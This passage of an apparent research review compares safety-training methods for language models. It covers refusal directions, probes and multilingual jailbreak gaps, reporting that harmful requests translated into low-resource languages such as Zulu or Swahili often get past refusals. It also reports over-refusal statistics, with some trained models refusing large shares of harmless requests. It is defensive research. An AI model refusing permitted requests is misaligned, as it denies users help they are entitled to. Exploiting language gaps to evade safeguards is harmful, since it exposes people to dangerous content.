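In both models, the refusal rate was 7 points higher after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, and accuracy on most mathematics tests held steady or rose. But the choice of supervised dataset changed the refusal rate by 34 points in the DeepSeek model and 22 in Qwen3-8B, so a developer could gain much more from a better dataset than from a change of method. The reward model also provided information that the supervised runs did not have. There was no test on harmless requests, so some of the extra refusals could be over-refusal.

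Chen and colleagues did measure over-refusal, using the harmless requests in XSTest. They compared GRPO with several supervised methods, the strongest of which was ThinkSafe, where a model learns from safe answers that it generated itself. Harmful answers in this table are for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Model | Harmful, start | Harmful, ThinkSafe | Harmful, GRPO | Over-refusal, ThinkSafe | Over-refusal, GRPO |
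|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% | 9.6% | 32.6% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 9.1% | 27.7% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% | 40.2% | 31.9% | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% | 27.1% | 18.8% | 1.6% | 25.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced harmful answers far more than GRPO did in the Qwen3 models, but GRPO reduced them more in the DeepSeek models. GRPO also made the last DeepSeek model refuse a quarter of the harmless requests. These results don't show that either method is safer in general.

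Supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench to 23.2%, only slightly lower than with GRPO alone. Chen and colleagues' own method, which also uses separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, reduced the rate to 4.0%, with 1.2% over-refusal.

### Algorithm or data

Cho and colleagues changed both the algorithm and the training data in their comparison. Their reinforcement learning models learned from their own answers, while the supervised ones learned from prepared reasoning examples. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to harmless questions, its refusals weakened much less than after training on human-written answers. Supervised training on a model's own answers might therefore preserve refusals about as well as reinforcement learning does.

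Chaudhry's counting experiment came close to the comparison needed to check this. It compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, using an equal number of sampled answers for each. On the same 300 test problems, GRPO scored 8.4 points higher after training on easy problems and 9.2 points higher after training on problems of mixed difficulty. Poor tuning of the supervised runs is unlikely to explain this lead, because Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for them on each set of training problems and only one recipe for GRPO.

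Training only on problems the model sometimes solved, which are the most useful ones for GRPO, did not help supervised fine-tuning. Drawing fresh answers closed less than a third of the gap between the two methods. Most of GRPO's advantage therefore seems to come from the training signal, not the choice of problems.

That conclusion is about learning to count, and Chaudhry did not test refusals. If supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers barely changes its accuracy, it may also barely change its refusals. A fair comparison would therefore need models that had gained about the same amount of skill.

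### Safety training meant to survive later fine-tuning

A developer can also try to make refusals harder to lose before releasing a model. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, modified GRPO for this purpose. Ordinary GRPO maximises the average reward of the current model. Their version maximises the lowest average reward that any model within a set distance of the current one could have, since later fine-tuning will probably produce one of those nearby models. For a single prompt, this amounts to maximising:

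−λ × ln(average of e^(−R/λ))

A smaller λ gives more weight to the worst answers. With λ = 0.2, a model whose answers all earn 0.8 scores 0.80, while a model that earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise scores only 0.45, despite its higher average reward of 0.9. Later training could easily make the second model's occasional bad answer more common. This matches the covariance limit, because reweighting can do little damage when all the likely answers are about equally safe.

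Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Mistral and a Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either ordinary GRPO or a robust method, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca or on school mathematics. The models trained with the robust method kept more of their refusals. The Mistral model trained this way also learned the mathematics equally well, scoring 56.2% compared with 55.5% for GRPO, so it did not keep its refusals simply by resisting the new training. In a separate experiment without safety prompts, the robust method preserved mathematical ability after training on code, scoring 64.5% compared with 42.3%.

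Later reinforcement learning could still weaken safety. After the team trained the Mistral models further with a reward for helpfulness, the models wrote longer answers, including more detailed answers to harmful requests. Safety scores fell for all of them, though less for those with a smaller λ. Rewarding detailed help conflicts with refusal much more directly than rewarding correct mathematics does, so the stability that Cho and colleagues measured may not extend to reinforcement learning in general.

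The robust method's protection also depends on the prompts used in safety training, because it limits the model's average distance from its original behaviour on those prompts. A model could stay close on them and still drift much further on harmful requests in a language the prompts did not include. The safety tests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, are in English.

### Refusals in several languages

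No published study appears to report refusal rates separately for several languages before and after a reinforcement learning run. Markasserithodi and colleagues came closest. Besides testing their trained Llama model on disguised English requests, they translated requests from two test sets into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. They published one combined refusal rate for the four languages on each set, along with a score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing the harmful answers were:

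| Source of requests | Refused before | Refused after | Harm score before | Harm score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 54% | 69% | 0.091 | 0.079 |
| JailbreakBench | 92% | 77% | 0.040 | 0.115 |

Refusals rose by 15 points on one set and fell by 15 on the other, so the average refusal rate across the two stayed at 73%. If each rate comes from one answer to each of a set's 100 requests, the margins of error for the changes are about 13 and 10 points, so both changes are probably real. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute the fall to a slight weakening of safety across languages during adapter training. The fall is more surprising because the model had become very cautious in English, complying with only 44% of XSTest's harmless requests.

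The results can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the model also went through supervised fine-tuning before this test. They also don't show which languages changed, and a rise in Zulu could have cancelled out a fall in Hmong. Answers that were neither refusals nor useful help may account for part of the difference, since the harm scores stayed low.

Related work on multilingual safety mostly uses training methods other than reinforcement learning. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* discusses preference optimisation under the heading of reward-based methods and mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback only as a baseline, without giving its results. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives compliance rates for ten languages after preference optimisation and other methods, none of which use reinforcement learning. Its results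 show that a combined rate can obscure large differences between languages. After preference optimisation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average compliance rate of 14.1% on MultiJail, but the rate was 3.5% in English and 97.5% in Swahili.

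## Evidence from the models' internal activations

A model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili may not internally represent the Swahili request as harmful, or it may represent the harm but still not refuse. Researchers can't distinguish these failures from compliance rates alone, so they examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request.

### Directions and probes

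At every layer, a model turns each token into a long list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B. Let h(x) be the list at the last token of request x. Researchers average h(x) over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtract:

d = mean of h(x) for harmful requests − mean of h(x) for harmless requests

v = d / length of d

score of a request: s(x) = h(x) · v

If each list had only two numbers, the harmful average might be (5, 6) and the harmless average (2, 2). Then d is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). The average score is 7.8 for harmful requests and 2.8 for harmless ones.

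In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed such a direction for a range of chat models and found that adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Many later papers call it the refusal direction, although they calculate it from harmful and harmless requests rather than from refused and answered ones.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to sort requests into harmful and harmless using only the model's activations. To test whether harm is encoded in the same way across languages, researchers train the probe on English requests and apply it to requests in another language. They usually report the AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect sorting.

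The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's score exceeds 5. In a language where every harmful request scores 4 and every harmless one scores 1, the AUC is 1, yet the model never refuses.

### Similar directions in 14 languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) reports that the refusal directions for different languages were roughly parallel. Interventions on the English direction also changed refusals in the other 13 languages, so it has some causal role in those languages too. However, activations for harmful and harmless requests were often less clearly separated outside English, and the team suggested that this weakens the signal to refuse.

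"Universal" here applies to languages in which the models already refuse reliably. This excludes Yoruba, in which Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests, compared with 1.9% in English. Before calculating the directions, the team also left out harmful requests that a model seemed more likely to answer than refuse. The parallel directions therefore mostly describe cases in which refusal works, and provide less evidence about why it fails.

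### Readable harm in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended the same test set to 23 languages. Averaged over three models, refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 78.9% in seven medium-resource and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The averages hide large differences between models. Each cell below gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, then for harmless ones:

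| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% / 0.4% | 92.7% / 0.4% | 97.9% / 2.0% |
| Swahili | 22.9% / 9.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 86.2% / 1.0% |
| Amharic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% | 72.7% / 14.4% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% / 39.8% | 20.8% / 9.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% |

A direction computed from the ten high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless requests even in languages where refusals were rare. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower on this direction on average, as in the example where the AUC is 1 and the model never refuses. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger amount.

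Aziz and colleagues then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to set a score threshold, and added the direction only when a request scored above it. This raised refusals of harmful requests in the low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The result supports their view that much of the problem is that the models fail to act on the signal.

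The explanation fits some models better than others. The team's classifier had flagged 67.8% of the harmful requests that Qwen still did not refuse. For Gemma, it had flagged only 6.3% of such requests, so nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed.

The fall in refusals also overstates the rise in compliance, because the judge model counted garbled answers as non-refusals. Some of Qwen's answers may well have been nonsense, since it scored only 26% to 28% on a four-option knowledge test in the four low-resource languages the test covered, little better than guessing. But the test may understate the models' ability in these languages, because Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili and still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as in English.

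### Weak links to English in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, came to a more pessimistic conclusion. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with native speakers correcting the translated requests and writing localised versions. For each language L, they measured how much of the English difference d reappeared:

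retained share = (d_English · d_L) / (d_English · d_English)

A difference that points the same way as the English one but is half as long gives 50%. A perpendicular one gives 0%.

For literal translations, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama-3.1-8B, at 27.3%. Localised requests gave similar results overall, so local phrasing is unlikely to be the main cause of the low shares. Oppong and colleagues concluded that harmful requests in these languages mostly fail to connect with the safety structure that the models learned in English.

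The two studies share two languages, Swahili and Amharic, and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so different models or languages can't fully explain the disagreement. They also examine Qwen's activations at almost the same depth, layer 15 in one study and layer 16 in the other.

The choice of measure partly explains this. Suppose the average scores of harmful and harmless requests are 10 points apart in English and 2 points apart in another language, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The other language then retains only 20% of the English gap, but if the scores are normally distributed, the AUC is still 0.92, so the two kinds of request remain easy to tell apart.

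This can't explain the negative values. A negative share means that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC far above 0.5. The prompts are the more likely explanation. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless requests into every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from a different dataset for English than for the African languages, and the Twi examples came from a parallel English-Twi corpus. The differences they measured between harmful and harmless requests therefore also reflect topic, style and source, so a low retained share doesn't necessarily mean a weak safety signal.

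Oppong and colleagues' own probes support the same conclusion. In Mistral, the English-trained probe gave Swahili requests a fairly high probability of being unsafe, although the retained share was −7.4%. They describe their evidence as correlational and warn that Amharic may distort the measurements because the models split it into many small fragments.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

The result of Aziz and colleagues also depends on its harmless examples. These were everyday instructions that differ from the harmful requests in much more than harm, so a probe could separate the two by topic or wording. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, therefore trained probes on two kinds of English data. The easy data paired blatantly harmful requests with everyday instructions, while the hard data came from XSTest, where the harmless requests use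 alarming words.

This table brings together the three studies' results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Measure | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Aziz and colleagues) | 22.9% | 4.4% |
| Share of English difference retained (Oppong and colleagues) | −1.1% | −1.2% |
| AUC, easy harmless requests (Balani and Panda) | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| AUC, look-alike harmless requests (Balani and Panda) | 0.786 | 0.561 |

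With look-alike requests, the probe was barely better than guessing in Amharic, while its AUC was 0.993 in French and 0.931 in Hindi. Aya-Expanse-8B, a Cohere model, showed the same pattern. The probe's performance fell most in the three low-resource languages, Swahili, Telugu and Amharic.

Translation errors may account for some of that loss. "How do I kill a computer process?" is harmless only because of its last two words, and a small mistake there could erase the difference the probe relies on. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the requests back into English. Telugu scored about as well as Vietnamese, but its AUC fell by 0.208, compared with 0.019 for Vietnamese. That makes poor translation a less likely explanation, although a score for overall similarity can miss an error in one crucial word. How finely the model splits each language into tokens may also matter.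 Resource level was no longer a significant predictor once the analysis also accounted for this, but nine languages are too few to separate the effects of resource level and token splitting.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) made another kind of close match by replacing only the harmful phrase in each of 385 requests and keeping the sentence structure and length. They then trained separate probes in 18 languages. The probes' AUC was at least 0.85 in high- and medium-resource languages and in a lower-resource group that included Swahili, but in the late layers it fell close to chance in Yoruba and Zulu. A mismatch with English can't explain that drop, because the Yoruba and Zulu probes were trained on examples in those languages.

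Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right. For blatantly harmful requests in a language such as Swahili, the models usually encode a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but often fail to refuse anyway. For subtler requests, and in the languages the models handle worst, the signal seems to be weak. The claim that low-resource failures are "not representation failures" is too broad. The claim that safety in these languages is an illusion is also too broad, and is hard to reconcile with Gemma's 86.2% refusal rate in Swahili.

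### From detecting harm to refusing

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for the point where a harm signal turns into a refusal. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages, using 100 harmful requests, each paired with a closely matched harmless one. The requests were in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

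In the middle of the network, the harm directions were nearly the same in all six languages. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The difference between harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. By the measure Oppong and colleagues used, Sarvam's Indian languages would retain roughly 53% to 60% of the English difference. Matched prompts and a model built for these languages probably help explain why this share is so much higher than the one they found.

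Kompella and Mahajan also calculated a separate direction from refused and answered requests. It was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and the change along it was largest near the end of the network. The harm signal still influenced refusals. Adding it at every step of the answer made the model refuse 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests that it would otherwise have answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones.

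Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised subnetworks, or experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts most closely associated with harm in each language. English shared five to seven of them with each Indian language in the middle layers, but only zero to two in the last layer. They call this a candidate explanation for the gap between languages, since they didn't test whether the change in experts causes it. They also studied only one reasoning model, so refusals may form differently in models that answer without written-out reasoning.

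*Who Bridges Safety?* looks at dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched for chains of neurons that were linked when models refused harmful requests, and found that nine other languages each shared a small set of these chains with English. Intervening on the shared chains affected refusals much more than intervening on the same number of random chains. Languages that shared more chains with English also had lower compliance rates before any intervention. More training data in a language could cause both, so this correlation alone doesn't show that sharing chains makes a language safer.

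### Which weights harmful fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning on harmful data in one language raises compliance in others, and Poppi and colleagues looked for the reason in the weights. They scored each weight by how far fine-tuning had moved it and how strongly it affected answers to harmful requests in a given language. They took the top 20% for each language and measured the overlap. The last column compares the fine-tuning language's harmful examples with harmless ones in the same language:

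| Model | Fine-tuning language | Overlap with four other languages | Overlap with harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | English | 61.5%–90.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Italian | 54.3%–83.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Chinese | 50.4%–84.6% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 98.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | French | 67.2%–69.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hindi | 66.7%–71.2% | 50.8% |

Random sets would overlap by 20%. Poppi and colleagues concluded that some of the safety information in the models doesn't depend on language, which would explain why the damage spreads.

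The harmless comparison is an imperfect baseline because the harmless examples differed in content, whereas the harmful ones were translations of one another. Any text might overlap heavily with its own translation, whether or not it concerns safety. A better baseline would compare the same harmless examples in two languages.

Higher overlap also did not always come with a larger rise in compliance. After English fine-tuning of Qwen, overlap was 90.5% for Italian, 71.4% for Chinese, 67.7% for Bengali and 61.5% for Arabic, but compliance rose more in Chinese than in Italian, and more in Arabic than in Bengali. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that shared weights may influence behaviour differently in each language.

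### How far harmless fine-tuning moves the safety direction

Hawkins and colleagues examined activations after fine-tuning on harmless data. They calculated the difference between 44 harmful and 44 harmless English requests in each model, before and after training, at a layer about 80% of the way through the network. The change in that difference is the drift:

drift = d after fine-tuning − d before fine-tuning

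In five of the six models, English data caused the largest drift, yet the English-trained versions often stayed closest to their original compliance rate. The relation between drift and compliance varied by model:

| Models | Small drift | Larger drift |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | Largest rise in compliance | Compliance closer to the original rate |
| Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B | More refusals | Compliance closer to the original rate |
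| Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B | No consistent relation | No consistent relation |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small disturbance leaves a model uncertain, and that Llama then tends to comply while the larger Gemma and Qwen models tend to refuse. This explanation is possible, but the data are only correlations across nine fine-tuning languages per model. English alone could produce much of the pattern, since fine-tuning on it causes a large drift but a small change in compliance.

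The large English drift may also be due to the test requests, which were all in English. Training on English text may have affected their activations most directly. With Hindi requests, Hindi training might have caused the largest drift.

The researchers' distance measure adds more uncertainty. They used principal component analysis to reduce each drift from thousands of numbers to the two dimensions along which the models varied most, so the distance leaves out movement in any other dimension. If the analysis kept the first two of three numbers, a drift of (3, 4, 0) would have a distance of 5 and a drift of (1, 0, 6) would have a distance of 1, although the second drift is longer. Distance also has no sign, so a change that strengthened the harm signal could look the same as one that weakened it.

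A more direct test would measure harm scores and the AUC in every language before and after fine-tuning, using harmless requests closely matched to the harmful ones. If refusals fell but the AUC held steady, fine-tuning would have weakened the model's response to harm. A lower AUC would mean that fine-tuning had damaged the harm signal. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

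## Training intended to close the gap

Training a model to close the compliance gap also helps test what causes the gap. If the model rarely refuses in Swahili because it was trained on no Swahili safety data, adding some should help. If it has already learned to refuse but doesn't in Swahili, training it to respond as it does in English may be enough.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, which reviewed 50 studies, sorts the methods into better data, new training objectives and direct changes to a model's internals. Several of its examples are separate filters trained to screen requests or answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave such a filter out, so the chat model itself has to be fixed.

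In 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues tried to close the gap between languages by training on the Aya red-teaming prompts. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that the 2024 study compared supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and varied the share of safety examples. Several later studies also test models in languages left out of training, which shows whether any improvement carries over to them.

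### Preference training in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal as the better answer and a harmful reply as the worse one. They applied DPO to two Llama-3.1 models that others had already modified to remove most refusals, so the refusals they measured afterwards came largely from the new training.

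Each language had 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests. The table gives averages for the six languages that the study classes as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian), calculated from the figures for each language:

| Training languages | Training pairs | Compliance, 8B | Answers in the right language, 8B | Compliance, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 84.4% | 68.7% |
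| English | 2,889 | 3.3% | 49.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 69.3% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 6.0% | 70.3% | 0.8% |

Results from the larger model support the study's conclusion that English data alone is not enough. Training on English cut the model's compliance in Slovenian from 73.3% to 19.8%, while training on all 12 languages cut it to 1.5%. Refusal therefore transferred only partially from English to Slovenian. However, the English run used a twelfth as much data, so quantity may explain some of the difference.

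Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training on all 12 languages gave the lowest compliance for both models, but their results show this only for the 70B model. On the 8B model, English-only training gave lower compliance than training on all 12 languages.

One reason may be that the 8B model often stopped answering in the language of the request. After English-only training, 23.4% of its answers to Slovak requests were in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages did not solve the problem, since only 22.3% of its answers to French requests were in French. The 70B model almost always used the right language.

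A refusal in the wrong language still counts as a refusal, but the user may not understand it, and it is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it answers in the right language. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore recommend measuring language consistency alongside compliance. In their single-language runs on the 8B model, the Italian and Portuguese runs kept the most answers in Slovak (78.6% and 70.7%) and also had the highest Slovak compliance (25.3% and 23.7%). After French training, Slovak compliance was only 1.9%, but just 7.6% of the answers were in Slovak.

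This also complicates the finding that refusals transfer better between related languages. The evidence is fairly clear for Spanish and Portuguese. Training on either one left compliance at about 2% in the other, compared with 24% to 26% in Latvian. At least 94% of the Spanish and Portuguese answers were in the right language. Polish and Czech also had low compliance after training on each other, but only about a quarter of the answers were in the right language. Relatedness also isn't the only factor, since training on English reduced compliance in Spanish and Portuguese to about 0.4%.

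General knowledge scores fell by less than half a point on average after training on all 12 languages. But on a small set of everyday writing tasks, the 8B model's average correctness score in the six low-resource languages fell from 2.05 to 1.71 out of 5.

The study did not test over-refusal, and every preferred answer in its training data was a refusal. When Neuwinger and colleagues later ran a public RefusEU model on MultiJail, its compliance rate rounded to 0.0% across nine languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which RefusEU does not cover. The refusal training may have transferred extremely well to new languages, or the model may refuse almost everything, including harmless requests.

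### Harmful requests with harmless counterparts

Neuwinger and colleagues' template method targets over-refusal by training on their matched harmful and harmless requests. They expanded 2,000 English training requests into 44 languages and added versions that mention local groups, places and events. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, wrote the refusals and the helpful answers, and a judge model checked them.

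Supervised fine-tuning came first, with general instructions supplying 73.5% of the training signal. DPO followed, using answers from the fine-tuned model. For Apertus, 91% of the DPO pairs concerned harmless requests, so DPO mostly taught the model when to help.

The table gives results for three released chat models on requests from HarmBench, which the team kept out of training. "Other" is the average over the non-English languages:

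| Model | Stage | Compliance, English | Compliance, other | Over-refusal, other | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Released | 5.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| | Supervised | 2.4% | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| | Supervised, then DPO | 0.9% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Released | 1.3% | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| | Supervised | 1.5% | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| | Supervised, then DPO | 0.3% | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2% |
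| Llama-3.1-8B | Released | 9.9% | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| | Supervised | 0.7% | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| | Supervised, then DPO | 0.2% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5% |

Olmo's average compliance gap shrank from 20.2 points to 2.6, but it then refused about a fifth of the harmless requests. Apertus improved on both measures. All three models lost between 7 and 16 points in school mathematics, and Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 72.0% to 63.6%.

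The repair also reduced compliance in 16 languages that were absent from the training data. On translated requests, Apertus's compliance fell from 11.0% to 2.3% in those languages, compared with a fall from 10.2% to 1.1% in the trained ones. Llama's fell from 16.0% to about 2% in both groups. Many of the 16 have a close relative in the training set, such as Portuguese for Galician, but Basque has no known relatives and Apertus's compliance there still fell from 13.7% to 1.7%. Transfer was weakest in Zulu, where Apertus's compliance fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%.

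Results for single languages are rougher, since some have fewer than 30 answers that the judge could score, but they show who benefited:

| Model and language | Compliance before | Compliance after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Albanian | 10.8% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Apertus, Yoruba | 26.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 27.3% |
| Olmo, Swahili | 20.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 45.1% |
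| Olmo, Amharic | 5.8% | 23.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The models were trained on all four languages. The training clearly worked in Albanian, where compliance with requests that mention local people or places also fell, from 10.7% to 0.6%. In Yoruba and Swahili, the models seem to have learned to refuse without learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. Probes of other models' activations also distinguished poorly between the two kinds of request in Swahili and Amharic.

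Olmo's compliance in Amharic quadrupled. Its ability to write Amharic may have improved faster than its ability to refuse in the language, but the published rates are not enough to confirm this.

The averages may also overstate over-refusal, because the judge counts partial and hedged answers as refusals. Most of the over-refusal that appeared after supervised fine-tuning disappears if only full refusals count.

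### Copying a stronger model's refusals

Training a model on safe answers can also make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Max Zhang and colleagues collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages, then trained adapters for three open-weight models to reproduce those answers. They tested the models on MultiJail, which includes six languages absent from the training data.

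The hope was that the smaller models would take on o1-mini's low compliance rate of 3.1%. Compliance rose instead:

| Model | Compliance before | After all answers | After plain refusals only | Mathematics before | After all answers | After plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
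| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |

Gemma's compliance rate rose the most, by 16.6 points. It averaged 19.7% over five repeated runs, so an unlucky seed does not explain the rise. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of an adapter produced a similar rate, 19.8%, so the adapter was not the cause either. Llama's rise of 1.4 points was not statistically significant.

The researchers blame much of this on borderline answers, which are safe but discuss a sensitive subject at length. For example, when a user asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, the teacher model, o1-mini, discussed the question and explained why any apparent benefits could not be separated from his crimes. The fine-tuned Gemma model began similarly but then listed some of his ideas. A student model can learn from its teacher to discuss dangerous topics without learning to do so safely.

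A judge model classified 33.1% of o1-mini's answers as borderline, 57.2% as plain refusals and 9.7% as neither. Training on the plain refusals alone lowered compliance below its starting point in Llama and Qwen, and reduced Gemma's rise in compliance from 16.6 points to 7.0. It did not remove the losses in mathematics.

This supports the explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. The filter also removed the "neither" group, which could include irrelevant answers and answers that complied with a harmful request. Even a few of these compliant answers could teach a model to comply. The study did not test for over-refusal.

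Copying another model's refusals can't be the whole problem, because Neuwinger and colleagues trained on refusals from Gemma-4-31B and greatly reduced compliance. They had checked the answers, included harmless counterparts and mixed in a large amount of general data. Any of these could explain the better result.

Training can also fail by making a model better at answering in a language but no better at refusing. This happened with Qwen in Swahili, which was not among the training languages. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. After training, that share had fallen by about 10 points, and the share of unsafe answers had risen by a similar amount.

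### Learning from the model's own English behaviour

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (May 2026) avoids outside answers altogether. One model plays both teacher and student:

1. The student sees a harmful request in, say, Bengali.
2. The teacher sees the same request along with its English version, and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali.
3. Training changes the student's weights so that its probabilities for each next token move closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

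The answers used for training can come from the teacher or the student. In either case, tokens count for more when the teacher is sure of its choice and the student disagrees:

weight = (1 − H) × (1 − p)

H measures the teacher's uncertainty, from 0 when it is certain to 1 when its 32 most likely tokens are equally probable. The student's probability for the teacher's most likely token is p. At the start of a refusal, H might be 0.1 and p 0.2, which gives a weight of 0.72. For a routine word with H at 0.4 and p at 0.9, the weight is 0.06.

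Training used requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the test covered these languages plus Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. The study counts both unsafe and invalid answers as failures, so its failure rates are not compliance rates. With answers sampled from the student, Llama-3-8B's failure rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0% on average, and from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili, which was not used in training.

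The most informative test changed what the teacher could see. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with general knowledge measured by a multilingual multiple-choice test:

| What the teacher sees besides the original request | Failures | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.2% | 48.2% |
| A ready-made refusal | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| The English version | 7.0% | 30.3% |
| The instruction to reason in English | 8.0% | 34.6% |
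| The English version and the instruction | 2.0% | 48.2% |

With both kinds of help, the model could generate safer answers without another model writing them. This suggests that it already had much of what it needed to refuse but did not use it in other languages. That fits the finding that models often encode that a request in a low-resource language is harmful but do not act on it.

The ready-made refusals did much worse. They left general-knowledge accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may have stopped giving usable answers to ordinary questions. The token weights mattered less than the teacher's extra information, since the failure rate was still only 3.3% without the weights.

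The method helps less when a model writes a language badly. Qwen3-8B's failure rate in Swahili fell from 94.9% to 63.8% when it was trained with answers sampled from the teacher, but 57.1% of its answers were still invalid and 6.7% were unsafe. If 87% were invalid before training, as in the o1-mini experiment, only about 8% were unsafe. Most of the improvement would then have come from safe answers replacing invalid ones, with little change in compliance. The main results also don't cover harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they don't rule out over-refusal.

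In 2025, Zhao and colleagues introduced multilingual reward-gap optimisation (MPO), which also uses English as the standard. A reward gap is how much more a model favours a safe answer than an unsafe one. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes MPO as reducing the difference between the rewards in high-resource and low-resource languages. If the gap were 5 in English and 1 in Swahili, training would push the Swahili gap towards 5.

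Independent results for MPO are mixed. In the self-distillation study, MPO reduced Llama-3-8B's average failure rate from 21.2% to 11.8% and barely affected general knowledge, but failures in Bengali rose from 14.0% to 22.2%. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public MPO version of Llama-3.1-8B, counting only unsafe answers as failures. Compliance outside English averaged 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for the released model, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of MPO's benefit in the self-distillation study may therefore have come from fewer invalid answers.

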